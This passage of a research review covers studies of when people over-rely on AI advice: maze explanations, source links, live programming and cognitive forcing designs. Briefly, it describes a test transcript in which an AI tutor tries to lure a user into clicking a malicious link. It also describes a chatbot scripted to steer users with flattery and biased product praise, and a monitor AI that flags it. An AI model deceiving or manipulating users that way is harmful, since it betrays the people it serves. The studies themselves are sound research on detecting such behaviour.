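Half of the 76 participants compared highlights with written directions in medium mazes. According to the workshop paper's coefficients, they gave up about 25 credits for highlights and 7 for written directions. The other half saw highlights in both medium and easy mazes and gave up about 27 credits for them in medium mazes and 10 in easy ones. These sums are small, because 100 credits were worth only 10 cents in medium mazes and 5 cents in easy ones. The second group therefore gave up about 2.7 cents for highlights in medium mazes and half a cent in easy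 ones.

The prices suggest that people meant to use the highlights. Someone who planned to accept every suggestion without checking it would have had no reason to pay for an explanation and should have taken the 100 credits each time.

The prices reflect accuracy as well as saved effort, because participants earned the credits only for right answers, and highlights made right answers more likely. Suppose someone would get 80% of the mazes right with the suggestion alone and 95% with highlights. At an offer of 100 credits, the harder task pays 80 on average, and the easier one pays the same at an offer of about 84. This person would give up about 16 credits for the highlights even if they didn't mind the effort.

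The formula that Vasconcelos and colleagues print for updating the offers does not match the halving search they describe. Someone who always chose the easier task would end up giving up 98 credits under a halving search but only 67 under the printed formula, which would raise the offer instead of lowering it the second time they chose that task. The formula may be a misprint, but if the software used it, the final offers do not show the point at which people were indifferent, and the exact prices mean little.

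### Less work, or errors that are easier to see

Highlights make checking less work, which is the focus of the effort account, but they also make a careful check more likely to find the error. In the terms of the rule for when to check, they lower *c* and raise *d*. Either change could explain the fall from 67% to 27% in hard mazes, and so could either explain the differences between highlights, written directions and blue paths. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says the lesson of the studies is that explanations for hard tasks should "make errors of AI easy to spot", which covers both changes.

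Inability alone can't easily explain the 67%. If people had ignored the AI, tried to solve every hard maze themselves and got only half of them right, with their mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong exits, they would have picked the AI's wrong exit about 17% of the time. Most of the 67% must therefore come from people taking the AI's suggestion. The figure doesn't show whether they took it straight away, which would be unwillingness to check, or only after ten minutes of getting lost in the maze, which would be closer to inability.

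The published results on overreliance cover which exits people chose, not what they looked at. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a comparison of studies on how people respond to AI errors, classes the maze work as a study of reliance, not verification. Participants were asked whether they had solved the maze first, checked the suggestion or always accepted it, but Vasconcelos and colleagues do not report the answers for the maze studies.

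Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI may still have thought about it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people who got only an explanation from the AI overrelied more than people who got other kinds of help, but people also learned more about the task when they mostly got explanations alone. Across participants, overreliance had almost no correlation with learning (*r* = 0.008). People who learn from an explanation have presumably engaged with it, even if they end up with the wrong answer.

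A better test of the effort account would hold one of the two changes fixed. For example, an experimenter could make everyone trace the whole path before answering and vary only how visible the wall was. Any difference would then come from people's ability to see the error.

Highlights may also have changed what people thought of the AI. Participants got no feedback in the main trials, but those with highlights could see when a path crossed a wall and so learn during the session that the AI was often wrong. Those with only the suggestion had to solve a maze to learn this. If highlights raised people's estimate of the error rate (*q* in the rule), they gave people another reason to check.

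### An AI with little authority

The researchers tried to keep trust from obscuring the effects of the cost of checking. They called the system "the AI" and gave it no human traits. They called its answers "suggestions", stressed that people could reject them, and said nothing about how accurate the AI was. Their pilot studies had shown that giving the AI a name, stating its accuracy, or including a detail like a progress bar could change the results.

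This was a sensible way to isolate the cost of checking, but the studies therefore provide little evidence about how far people defer to a machine they respect. The blue paths come closest to testing this. If people ranked the machine's judgement above the evidence in front of them, some should have followed the blue path through the wall, but none of the 15 did. The same result would be more surprising with a hospital's diagnostic system. A maze leaves very little room for deference because no expertise could make a path through a wall valid, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system can wonder whether it has detected something real.

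Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say their findings may not apply to high-stakes decisions, to open-ended tasks with no single right answer, or to people who use an AI for a long time. They defend the task by comparing it to chess, where an AI can suggest a move and show how the game might continue. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that the cash bonuses stand in for other benefits, such as more interesting work.

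The maze experiments also used better explanations than most real systems provide. The researchers deliberately made them flawless so that differences in quality would not affect the results. Many real systems instead show which features of a case contributed most to the AI's answer. A list of features can be accurate and still leave the user unable to tell whether the answer is right. The maze results therefore apply to explanations that let people verify the answer, and lists of features may help people much less.

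### Replications and two abandoned studies

Apart from the repeat of the highlight effect in Study 4, these experiments have had little replication. In *WebXAII*, Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the screens and procedure of Study 1 with their own software for running experiments. They generated a few new mazes because they did not have the originals, and they did not run the study on participants. Their software could not handle Study 5, because participants' choices in that study determine what they see next.

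*Guided By AI* (2024) offers at best weak support for the maze results. It reports that people exploring data with an AI's help overrelied on it more when the task was harder (2.97% compared with 1.45%), which resembles Study 1's result. But these figures are the share of accepted suggestions that were irrelevant, not the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The AI was also less accurate in the harder task, so people would have accepted more bad suggestions there even if they had been equally careful in both.

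Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves produced the evidence that fits their hypotheses least well. Before the maze studies, they preregistered two studies with similar hypotheses in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They saw no sign of a large effect, stopped well short of the planned number of participants and did not publish the figures.

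The researchers' explanation is that five paragraphs were not much more work than one, because people could skim for keywords. Participants' written comments offer some support for this. Among those who had the hard version without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. The researchers also say they made a conceptual mistake in first assuming that explanations would add to the work in easy tasks. They later decided that explanations just don't reduce it.

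Both points are plausible, and the researchers deserve credit for disclosing the studies. But they decided that the hard version had been too easy only after the predicted effect failed to appear, and they explained the null result in medium mazes the same way. The model is hard to refute if any null result can be attributed to the task being too easy. To avoid this, researchers could time people on the task with and without the explanation before running the experiment, and use the time saved to predict how much overreliance should fall.

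## Explanations and sources meant to make checking easier in realistic tasks

In the maze experiments, a path that ran through a wall proved that the AI was wrong. Most explanations, such as a list of the factors behind a loan decision, offer no such proof. Researchers had tested explanations like these for years before the maze experiments, with discouraging results.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice alike

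Many early studies found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in almost all of these studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they never learn to spot its mistakes.

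Bansal and colleagues therefore ran a test in which the AI was about as good as the people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most.

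The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people got 89% right when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting that answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely offset each other.

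The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people with highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were easy for unaided people to avoid, and participants learned after each review whether they had judged it correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes may have taught people to rely on the AI less.

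The explanations for the logic questions help explain why agreement with wrong advice can rise. No automated method produced reasonable explanations, so the researchers wrote them. They condensed the explanations of right answers from a test preparation book, then made up an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants whose AI was wrong therefore read an argument designed to resemble one for a right answer.

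### Explanations that verify and explanations that persuade

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed a reason for the poor results. They argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Most researchers had instead tried to show people how the AI reached its answer. Knowing that may help an engineer fix the system, but it rarely helps a user judge whether a particular answer is right.

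They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, evidence that makes a solution quick to check even when it is slow to find. In a maze, the AI does the slow search and the person only has to trace the path.

The same kind of explanation can be enough to check one answer but not another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the opening lines, which praise the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the same work as judging it without the AI.

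In the rule for when to check, an explanation that helps a person verify the answer lowers the cost of a check (*c*) or raises the chance that a check finds an error (*d*). An explanation that persuades lowers the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong (*q*), whether the answer is right or wrong. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the person would have seen if the answer had been wrong. In the maze task, people given a wrong exit saw a path through a wall, but people given a wrong answer to a logic question saw another good argument.

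Verification is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld point out that a path through a wall shows only that this path fails; the maze may still have a solution. They also imagine a task in which people must find the exit with the shortest route. They predict, but did not test, that a path to one exit would help little, because people would need to compare the shortest paths to all the exits.

Their main evidence is a table of 29 published results. They judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer in 24 of them. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of those 24, and in all three they also did so without explanations. In the other five results, which include the maze work, the explanation did allow verification, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

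The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public. The split would be more convincing if independent raters had sorted the explanations without knowing the results. The table records overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often people accepted wrong answers.

### Easy and hard decisions about biographies

In an experiment from *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), highlights reduced overreliance only in easy decisions. This seems at first to contradict the maze results, where highlighted paths reduced overreliance mainly in hard mazes.

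The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer. For 97 of the participants, it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its suggestion. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If a share *a* of them chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score was

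1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong had scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

On the easiest biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more. The odds ratios in the fitted model imply that the two groups accepted wrong suggestions at the same rate at a score of about 0.5, where about 60% of unaided people choose the same profession.

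The two experiments can be reconciled, because difficulty means something different in each. Suppose that someone checks the AI's answer either way, and that an explanation changes the cost of a check from *c*₀ to *c*₁ and the chance of finding an error from *d*₀ to *d*₁. The explanation is then worth

(*c*₀ − *c*₁) + *q*(*L* − *k*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀),

where *L* is the loss from an error that gets through and *k* is the cost of correcting one. The first part is the work saved, and the second is the value of the extra errors found.

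Highlighting a path saves more work in a bigger maze, and a path that crosses a wall is clearly wrong whatever the maze's size. The biographies took similar effort to judge whether they were easy or hard, so highlights saved little work on any of them. Highlights could help only by making errors easier to see, and that depended on what the reader already knew. A reader who is sure that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI relied on a misleading word, but a reader torn between surgeon and physician sees only some words that favour the AI's choice.

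This account fits both experiments, but neither tested it. A better test would vary both kinds of difficulty in a single task, for example with biographies that were short or long and clear or ambiguous. The pattern in the biographies also needs stronger evidence. The effect of highlights changed with difficulty, but that change only just reached significance (*p* = 0.039). When Zhang and colleagues compared people's answers with those they gave without the AI, wrong suggestions increased agreement with the AI's answer at every level of difficulty. Highlights did not significantly change the size of that increase, even on the easy biographies.

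### Explanations and links from a chatbot

Chatbots usually explain their answers with facts that a reader could look up. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether such explanations help and whether links to sources do any better. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

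| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what an aid to verification should do. The acceptance rates for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Many participants would have given the same wrong answer without Theta, so the differences between the rows matter more than the rates themselves.

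Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the links, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them and 19.5% for people without links.

Part of the benefit may therefore not come from verification. If people who opened links would otherwise have done no better than anyone else, about 45% of the overall gain from links when the answer was wrong came from trials in which nobody opened one. The web addresses may have given some people a clue or made them think harder. People who open links may also be more careful in general, in which case reading the sources helped less than these figures suggest.

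People spent longer on a question when they opened a link, averaging 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes when they had links but opened none. They were paid the same however many questions they got right, so the effort account would predict that many people wouldn't open them.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They may have deferred to Theta even though comparing two numbers takes little effort, but these results don't establish that. People also accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, and Kim and colleagues did not record who noticed the contradictions.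 Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may also reflect those questions.

### Articles, passages and a second AI's opinion

The chatbot experiment doesn't show how well sources work when people do read them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, because it excluded most responses from people who had not opened the material provided. Its 162 participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts, such as where a study took place or what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

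One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search method ranked as most relevant to the answer. The last group saw an explanation written by a language model and had no access to the article.

The researchers report how often people accepted an answer and how often their judgement was correct. With 30% of answers wrong, these two figures give the share of wrong answers accepted:

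(acceptance − accuracy + 0.3)/0.6.

The acceptance rates in the table come from this calculation. The times are averages for correct judgements only.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

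The passages cut checking time by more than a quarter, and people who had them accepted no more wrong answers than people with the whole article. But they rejected more right answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out the evidence they needed. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats, people with the whole article had the highest average accuracy, although their lead over people with passages was not significant.

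The explanations saved even more time, but people who relied on them accepted most of the wrong answers. They couldn't open the article to compare the answer with it, so lack of effort wasn't the cause. They also had good reason to trust the explanations as a second opinion, because they had been told that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes produced arguments against a wrong answer anyway.

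The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. On a seven-point scale, people who read the explanations rated their trust at 5.4, compared with 4.1 for people given the article and 4.3 for people given passages. But they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

### Two candidate answers or a question in parts

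A system can also offer people more than one answer, so that they have to compare the answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that the language model GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. They compared this with subtask delegation, in which the model splits a question into parts, passes the uncertain ones to people and combines the results. The questions ranged from long stories and graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

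They tested both methods on questions where the model had little confidence in its answer. In the table, the model's answer is the one it gave most often in 20 attempts.

| Help given | Correct when the model was right (46 questions) | Correct when the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

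Seeing two candidate answers clearly helped people when the model was right. When it was wrong, the small improvement was not significant. Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance and report that people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But people did no worse on these questions than without help. The 61% also overstates how often people accepted wrong advice, because 22% of those who adopted a suggestion got the question right, so the second candidate was sometimes correct.

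The researchers also examined individual questions and concluded that whether suggestions helped depended largely on how much effort it took to check an answer. In a long story, people could use a suggested answer to decide what to look for. Questions about long stories made up 10 of the 24 cases in which a correct suggestion helped the majority reach the right answer. On tedious questions, people seemed to use the suggestions as a shortcut. In 15 cases, neither suggestion was correct and most people who saw them got the question wrong, although most people without suggestions had got it right. Each group gave only about three answers per question, so some majorities would have changed by chance.

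Subtask delegation can produce checks that are easy but don't address what people need to judge. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. Participants had to judge whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. The model split the transcript into ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover plants, and none of them asked about the tutor's behaviour. Delegation produced no right answers on any of the deception questions in the test.

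These results provide little evidence about overreliance, because GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers. People handled only about 20% of the parts, and almost none in the questions about long stories, where delegation improved accuracy by 25 percentage points. Xu and colleagues are also inconsistent about what participants saw. They describe people working without the model's answers in their results section, but their description of the screen includes the model's answer next to each part.

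### Checking code by running it

People can often check whether AI-generated code works by running it and looking at the output, without reading an explanation. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tried to make this easier with live programming, in which the editor continuously shows the values that each line of a program produces. Without it, a programmer has to choose which values to inspect, add commands to print them and run the program again after every change.

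In one task, 17 programmers had to find the most common pair of letters in a string and choose the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. They could use any of five AI suggestions, none of which handled ties correctly. Three of the nine people without live programming submitted wrong code that they believed worked, compared with none of the eight who had live programming. Five of those eight found the problem by looking at the values inside the program, which showed two pairs with the same count.

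One of the three people who submitted wrong code never ran it. The other two each ran only one suggestion and missed the tie. One of them had chosen a suggestion partly because of its comments, the notes that explain code to human readers. According to a comment at the top, the code resolved ties alphabetically. It didn't, and the values inside the program would have revealed the error.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.206). With groups this small, at least five of the nine people without live programming would have had to fail for the result to be significant. The evidence that live programming made checking easier is somewhat stronger. In a second task, using a table of data about dogs, people with live programming spent a median of 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others. They also reported less effort and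 frustration. Three people without live programming ran out of time in that task before they finished checking.

Running code tests only the cases that someone tries, and in the letter-pair task the researchers had supplied a string with a tie in it. Finding an error also creates more work. Everyone with live programming went on to debug the letter-pair code, and some ran out of time before they could fix it. In the rule's terms, live programming lowers *c* but may do little to lower *k*, the cost of correction.

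No larger repeat of the experiment seems to have appeared, but later studies of programming tools address related questions. *HiLDe* (2025) tested a coding assistant that involves the programmer while the model generates code. Participants spent longer evaluating suggestions before accepting them than they did with a standard assistant. They may have been more careful, or each check may have taken more work, and the times alone aren't enough to tell which.

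Newer coding agents also take many steps on their own, so a programmer may have to check a long record of actions as well as the finished code. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions of a coding agent, including questions about where it had gone wrong. They did better and worked faster with a visual display of the agent's steps than with ordinary logs. The experiment tested whether people can find mistakes when prompted, but not whether they would look for them unprompted before accepting the agent's work.

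### Displays of a model's evidence

Interactive displays can also show where a written answer came from. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a chatbot that draws on a database of foods, chemicals and diseases. A simpler early version put the chatbot's answer next to tables of the facts it had retrieved. Some of the five people who tried it fixated on the answer or trusted the tables too readily. The tables could also be hard to interpret. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the system failed to search for spinach, and the only sign was a missing row.

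The full version shows the evidence before the answer and lets users trace each claim back to its source paper. Six people with experience in food science used it to find mismatches between answers and evidence. Some also noticed gaps in the database from their own knowledge, but they could not detect missing information they didn't already know about. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure overreliance, so their study shows how people might use such a display but not whether it makes them accept fewer wrong answers. They also cite an experiment in which even experts on this kind of database trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

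### When an aid becomes another reason to believe

An aid makes checking easier when it leads people to evidence that would look different if the answer were wrong. The retrieved passages and the values inside a running program did this, but the model-written explanations often didn't, because the same system can argue fluently for a right answer or a wrong one. Links make checking easier for people who open them, but for those who don't, they may only make the answer look better supported. Several of Kim's participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

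A persuasive aid, such as an explanation, can also discourage people from using a better one, such as a link to a source. The rule for when to check implies that people check less when they think an error is less likely. In Kim's experiment, people opened a link for 27.9% of wrong answers without an explanation and 22.1% of those with one. For right answers, the drop was smaller, from 28.2% to 25.0%, and only marginally significant (*p* = 0.086), so this evidence is tentative.

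Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. In Kim's experiment, adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.7. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate chatbot, the explanation would improve their overall accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of the questions right with links and an explanation, compared with 69% with links alone. A company that measured only overall accuracy would therefore add the explanation, even though people would accept more of the chatbot's errors.

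None of this shows that people defer to machines. Someone who believes a good argument for a wrong answer may be responding to the argument rather than its source. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same explanation, telling half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did. If people accepted more wrong answers when they thought an AI wrote the explanation, that would support the idea that they defer to machines. If the label made no difference, the argument itself would be the more likely cause.

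## Making people think before they accept advice

Most people in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment never opened a source, so the sources could not help them check the answers. Cognitive forcing is meant to address this problem by interrupting people who would otherwise accept advice quickly. The idea comes from medicine, where it was originally meant to make doctors question their own hasty first impressions rather than a machine's suggestions.

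### Cognitive forcing in medical diagnosis

In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed cognitive forcing strategies for clinical decisions. People have since used the term for both a habit that doctors learn in training and a step built into their work. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes the habit as paying attention to one's own reasoning and deliberately switching to careful analysis when a quick judgement is likely to be misleading. Built-in steps, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, take effect when the doctor makes a decision, even if the doctor has forgotten the training. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They use the term only for built-in steps, which they say work better than training.

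Training has a mixed record. Sherbino, Yip and colleagues taught forcing strategies to 56 senior medical students and concluded that the students applied and retained them poorly. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a later controlled trial, which compared 145 students trained during a four-week emergency medicine placement with 46 who had no such training. Some of the test cases had more than one correct diagnosis, to catch students who stopped looking after finding one. Others had an uncommon diagnosis that students could miss if a more familiar one came to mind. The training did not reduce errors. But *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* also lists some successes, such as a study in which mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors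 made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, had doctors and medical students work through ten written cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Half of them had to complete a checklist called SLOW after each case. It asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct cases and the others 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one case fewer with the checklist to half a case more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

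The checklist did not slow people down significantly. People who had it took about 25 minutes in total, and the others took 23. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants clicked through the prompts. Only 76 of the 300 people they recruited gave usable answers, and most of the rest quit after a case or two, so the results may not apply to doctors treating real patients.

A lack of knowledge could also explain these failures. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, conclude that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. If a doctor doesn't know that a disease can cause a certain symptom, a pause won't help much. Forcing can prompt a check, but it can't do much about a low chance of finding the error (*d* in the rule for when to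 check). O'Sullivan and Schofield reply that their cases needed no advanced knowledge. But only one participant solved the case about base rates, which suggests that the others needed a skill, not just a reminder.

None of these trials involved AI advice. Cognitive forcing suits AI advice better in one way, because an interface can withhold an AI's suggestion until the person has had time to think, whereas a doctor can't delay their own first impression.

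### Finding the carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on a task that needs no medical training. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Workers picked the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten.

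A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which never had many. For example, if a plate held rice, chicken and carrots, the AI might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a worker could catch the error by noticing that the rice in the photograph was not on the list. The AI's explanation was less useful, because it gave only the carbohydrates saved by each replacement and how similar the flavours were.

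The researchers compared three forcing designs with two plain ones. In the plain designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of the two also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs worked as follows:

- Workers saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- Workers gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could revise the answer (a judge-first design).
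- Workers waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

Each worker did two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different design in each block. Some did a block with no AI. The table gives the results for the meals that the AI got wrong.

| Result when the AI was wrong | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
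| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Made the best decision overall | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Made the same decision overall as the AI | – | 30% | 26% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people with a plain design found the right ingredient 41 percentage points less often than people working alone, although both groups had the same photograph. Forcing recovered 19 of those points and significantly reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient, from 64% to 48%. Little of this agreement with the AI can be coincidence, because people working alone would have picked its wrong ingredient only about 6% of the time if their mistakes were spread evenly over the other nine ingredients.

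Measured on the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But this measure misses many people who were misled. If someone removed the carrots on the AI's advice and then chose a replacement other than the AI's top suggestion, that counts as their own mistake. The choice of which ingredient to remove is a better measure of overreliance, because that is where the AI was wrong.

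### The price in right answers

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with a plain design. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt when the AI was right. With one meal in four wrong, the success rate on the other three is

(overall rate − 0.25 × rate when the AI was wrong)/0.75.

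When the AI was right, this gives about 72% for the plain designs and 67% for forcing, a loss of about 5 points. Forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The balance would be different with a better AI. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right a share *p* of the time, forcing would improve their overall accuracy only when

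19(1 − *p*) > 5*p*,

which means when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. Rounding in the published figures could move this threshold by a few points in either direction. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion did much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine.

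The calculation also leaves out time. A 30-second wait on each of the 13 meals in a block, including the practice meal, adds six and a half minutes to a study that took 15 minutes on average.

### More thought, or a higher price for deferring

Buçinca and colleagues explain cognitive forcing with dual-process theory. They think people rarely weigh each suggestion and instead rely on a general view of whether the AI is competent, until an interruption makes them look at the evidence.

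Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that forcing makes deferring to the AI take more effort. In the meal task, someone who has to answer first has done most of the work before seeing the AI's advice, and someone who has to wait for the advice can study the photograph with almost no extra effort. On this view, people were already weighing up the effort, and forcing changed the result.

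The theoretical paper *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) proposes another mechanism, in which an early suggestion can keep people from thinking of other answers. Cognitive forcing may help because it gives them time to come up with alternatives, even if it doesn't make them try harder or trust the AI less.

The researchers found no significant differences between the three forcing designs in the meal experiment, so the results don't show whether the effort of deferring to the AI is all that matters. A clear difference would have helped, because clicking a button takes almost no effort, and if only effort mattered, advice on request should have had little effect. Even then, people who never clicked never saw the wrong suggestion, so they could avoid overreliance without thinking any harder about the AI's advice.

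Experiments that changed one feature of the forcing step at a time would be more useful. The table gives the most natural prediction of each explanation for a task in which people can find the errors.

| Forcing step | If it triggers thought | If it raises the price of deferring | If it leaves time for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wait before the suggestion, with the photograph hidden | Overreliance falls | No change, because people can't use the wait to check | Little change |
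| A wait after the suggestion appears, with the photograph visible | Falls | Falls | Little change, because the suggestion came first |
| A reminder to check every suggestion, with no wait | Falls | No change | Little change, if it comes with the suggestion |
| A longer wait before the suggestion, with the photograph visible | Little further change once people are thinking | Falls further, until there is time for a full check | Falls further, until people run out of ideas |

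The reminder would have to appear with both right and wrong suggestions. Otherwise people could use it to tell which suggestions were wrong, and a fall in overreliance would show only that they had done so.

### A dismissable warning and a required reply

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning that people could dismiss with the same kind of warning that required a written reply. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points in the two conversations, the chatbot tried to steer them with a manipulative technique, such as flattery or a biased product description. In one case, it praised a hotel that was rated lower and cost more than a similar one nearby. Participants could check the ratings and prices by following links to the listings.

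A separate AI monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a message named the suspected technique and asked the person to reconsider. Two other groups learned about the techniques beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The control group got no help.

| Help given | Steered choices that went the chatbot's way |
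|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Dismissable warning | 53.7% |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% |

The researchers had predicted that the required reply would work best, but only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no help. Half of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of people who got the dismissable warning.

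The two warning groups did not differ significantly, so requiring a reply did not necessarily make the warning worse. Based on the published averages and spreads, with 30 people in each group, the effect of requiring a reply could have ranged from lowering the chatbot's success by about one point to raising it by as much as 20, so a large benefit is unlikely. The writing exercise also added almost nothing to the briefing.

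The required reply did not help, perhaps because it did not make people think. The researchers set no minimum length and did not judge the content, so a single word was enough to continue. People may also have tired of the requirement, as the monitor raised about 13 alarms in 28 messages, about four of them at points where the researchers had not planned any manipulation.

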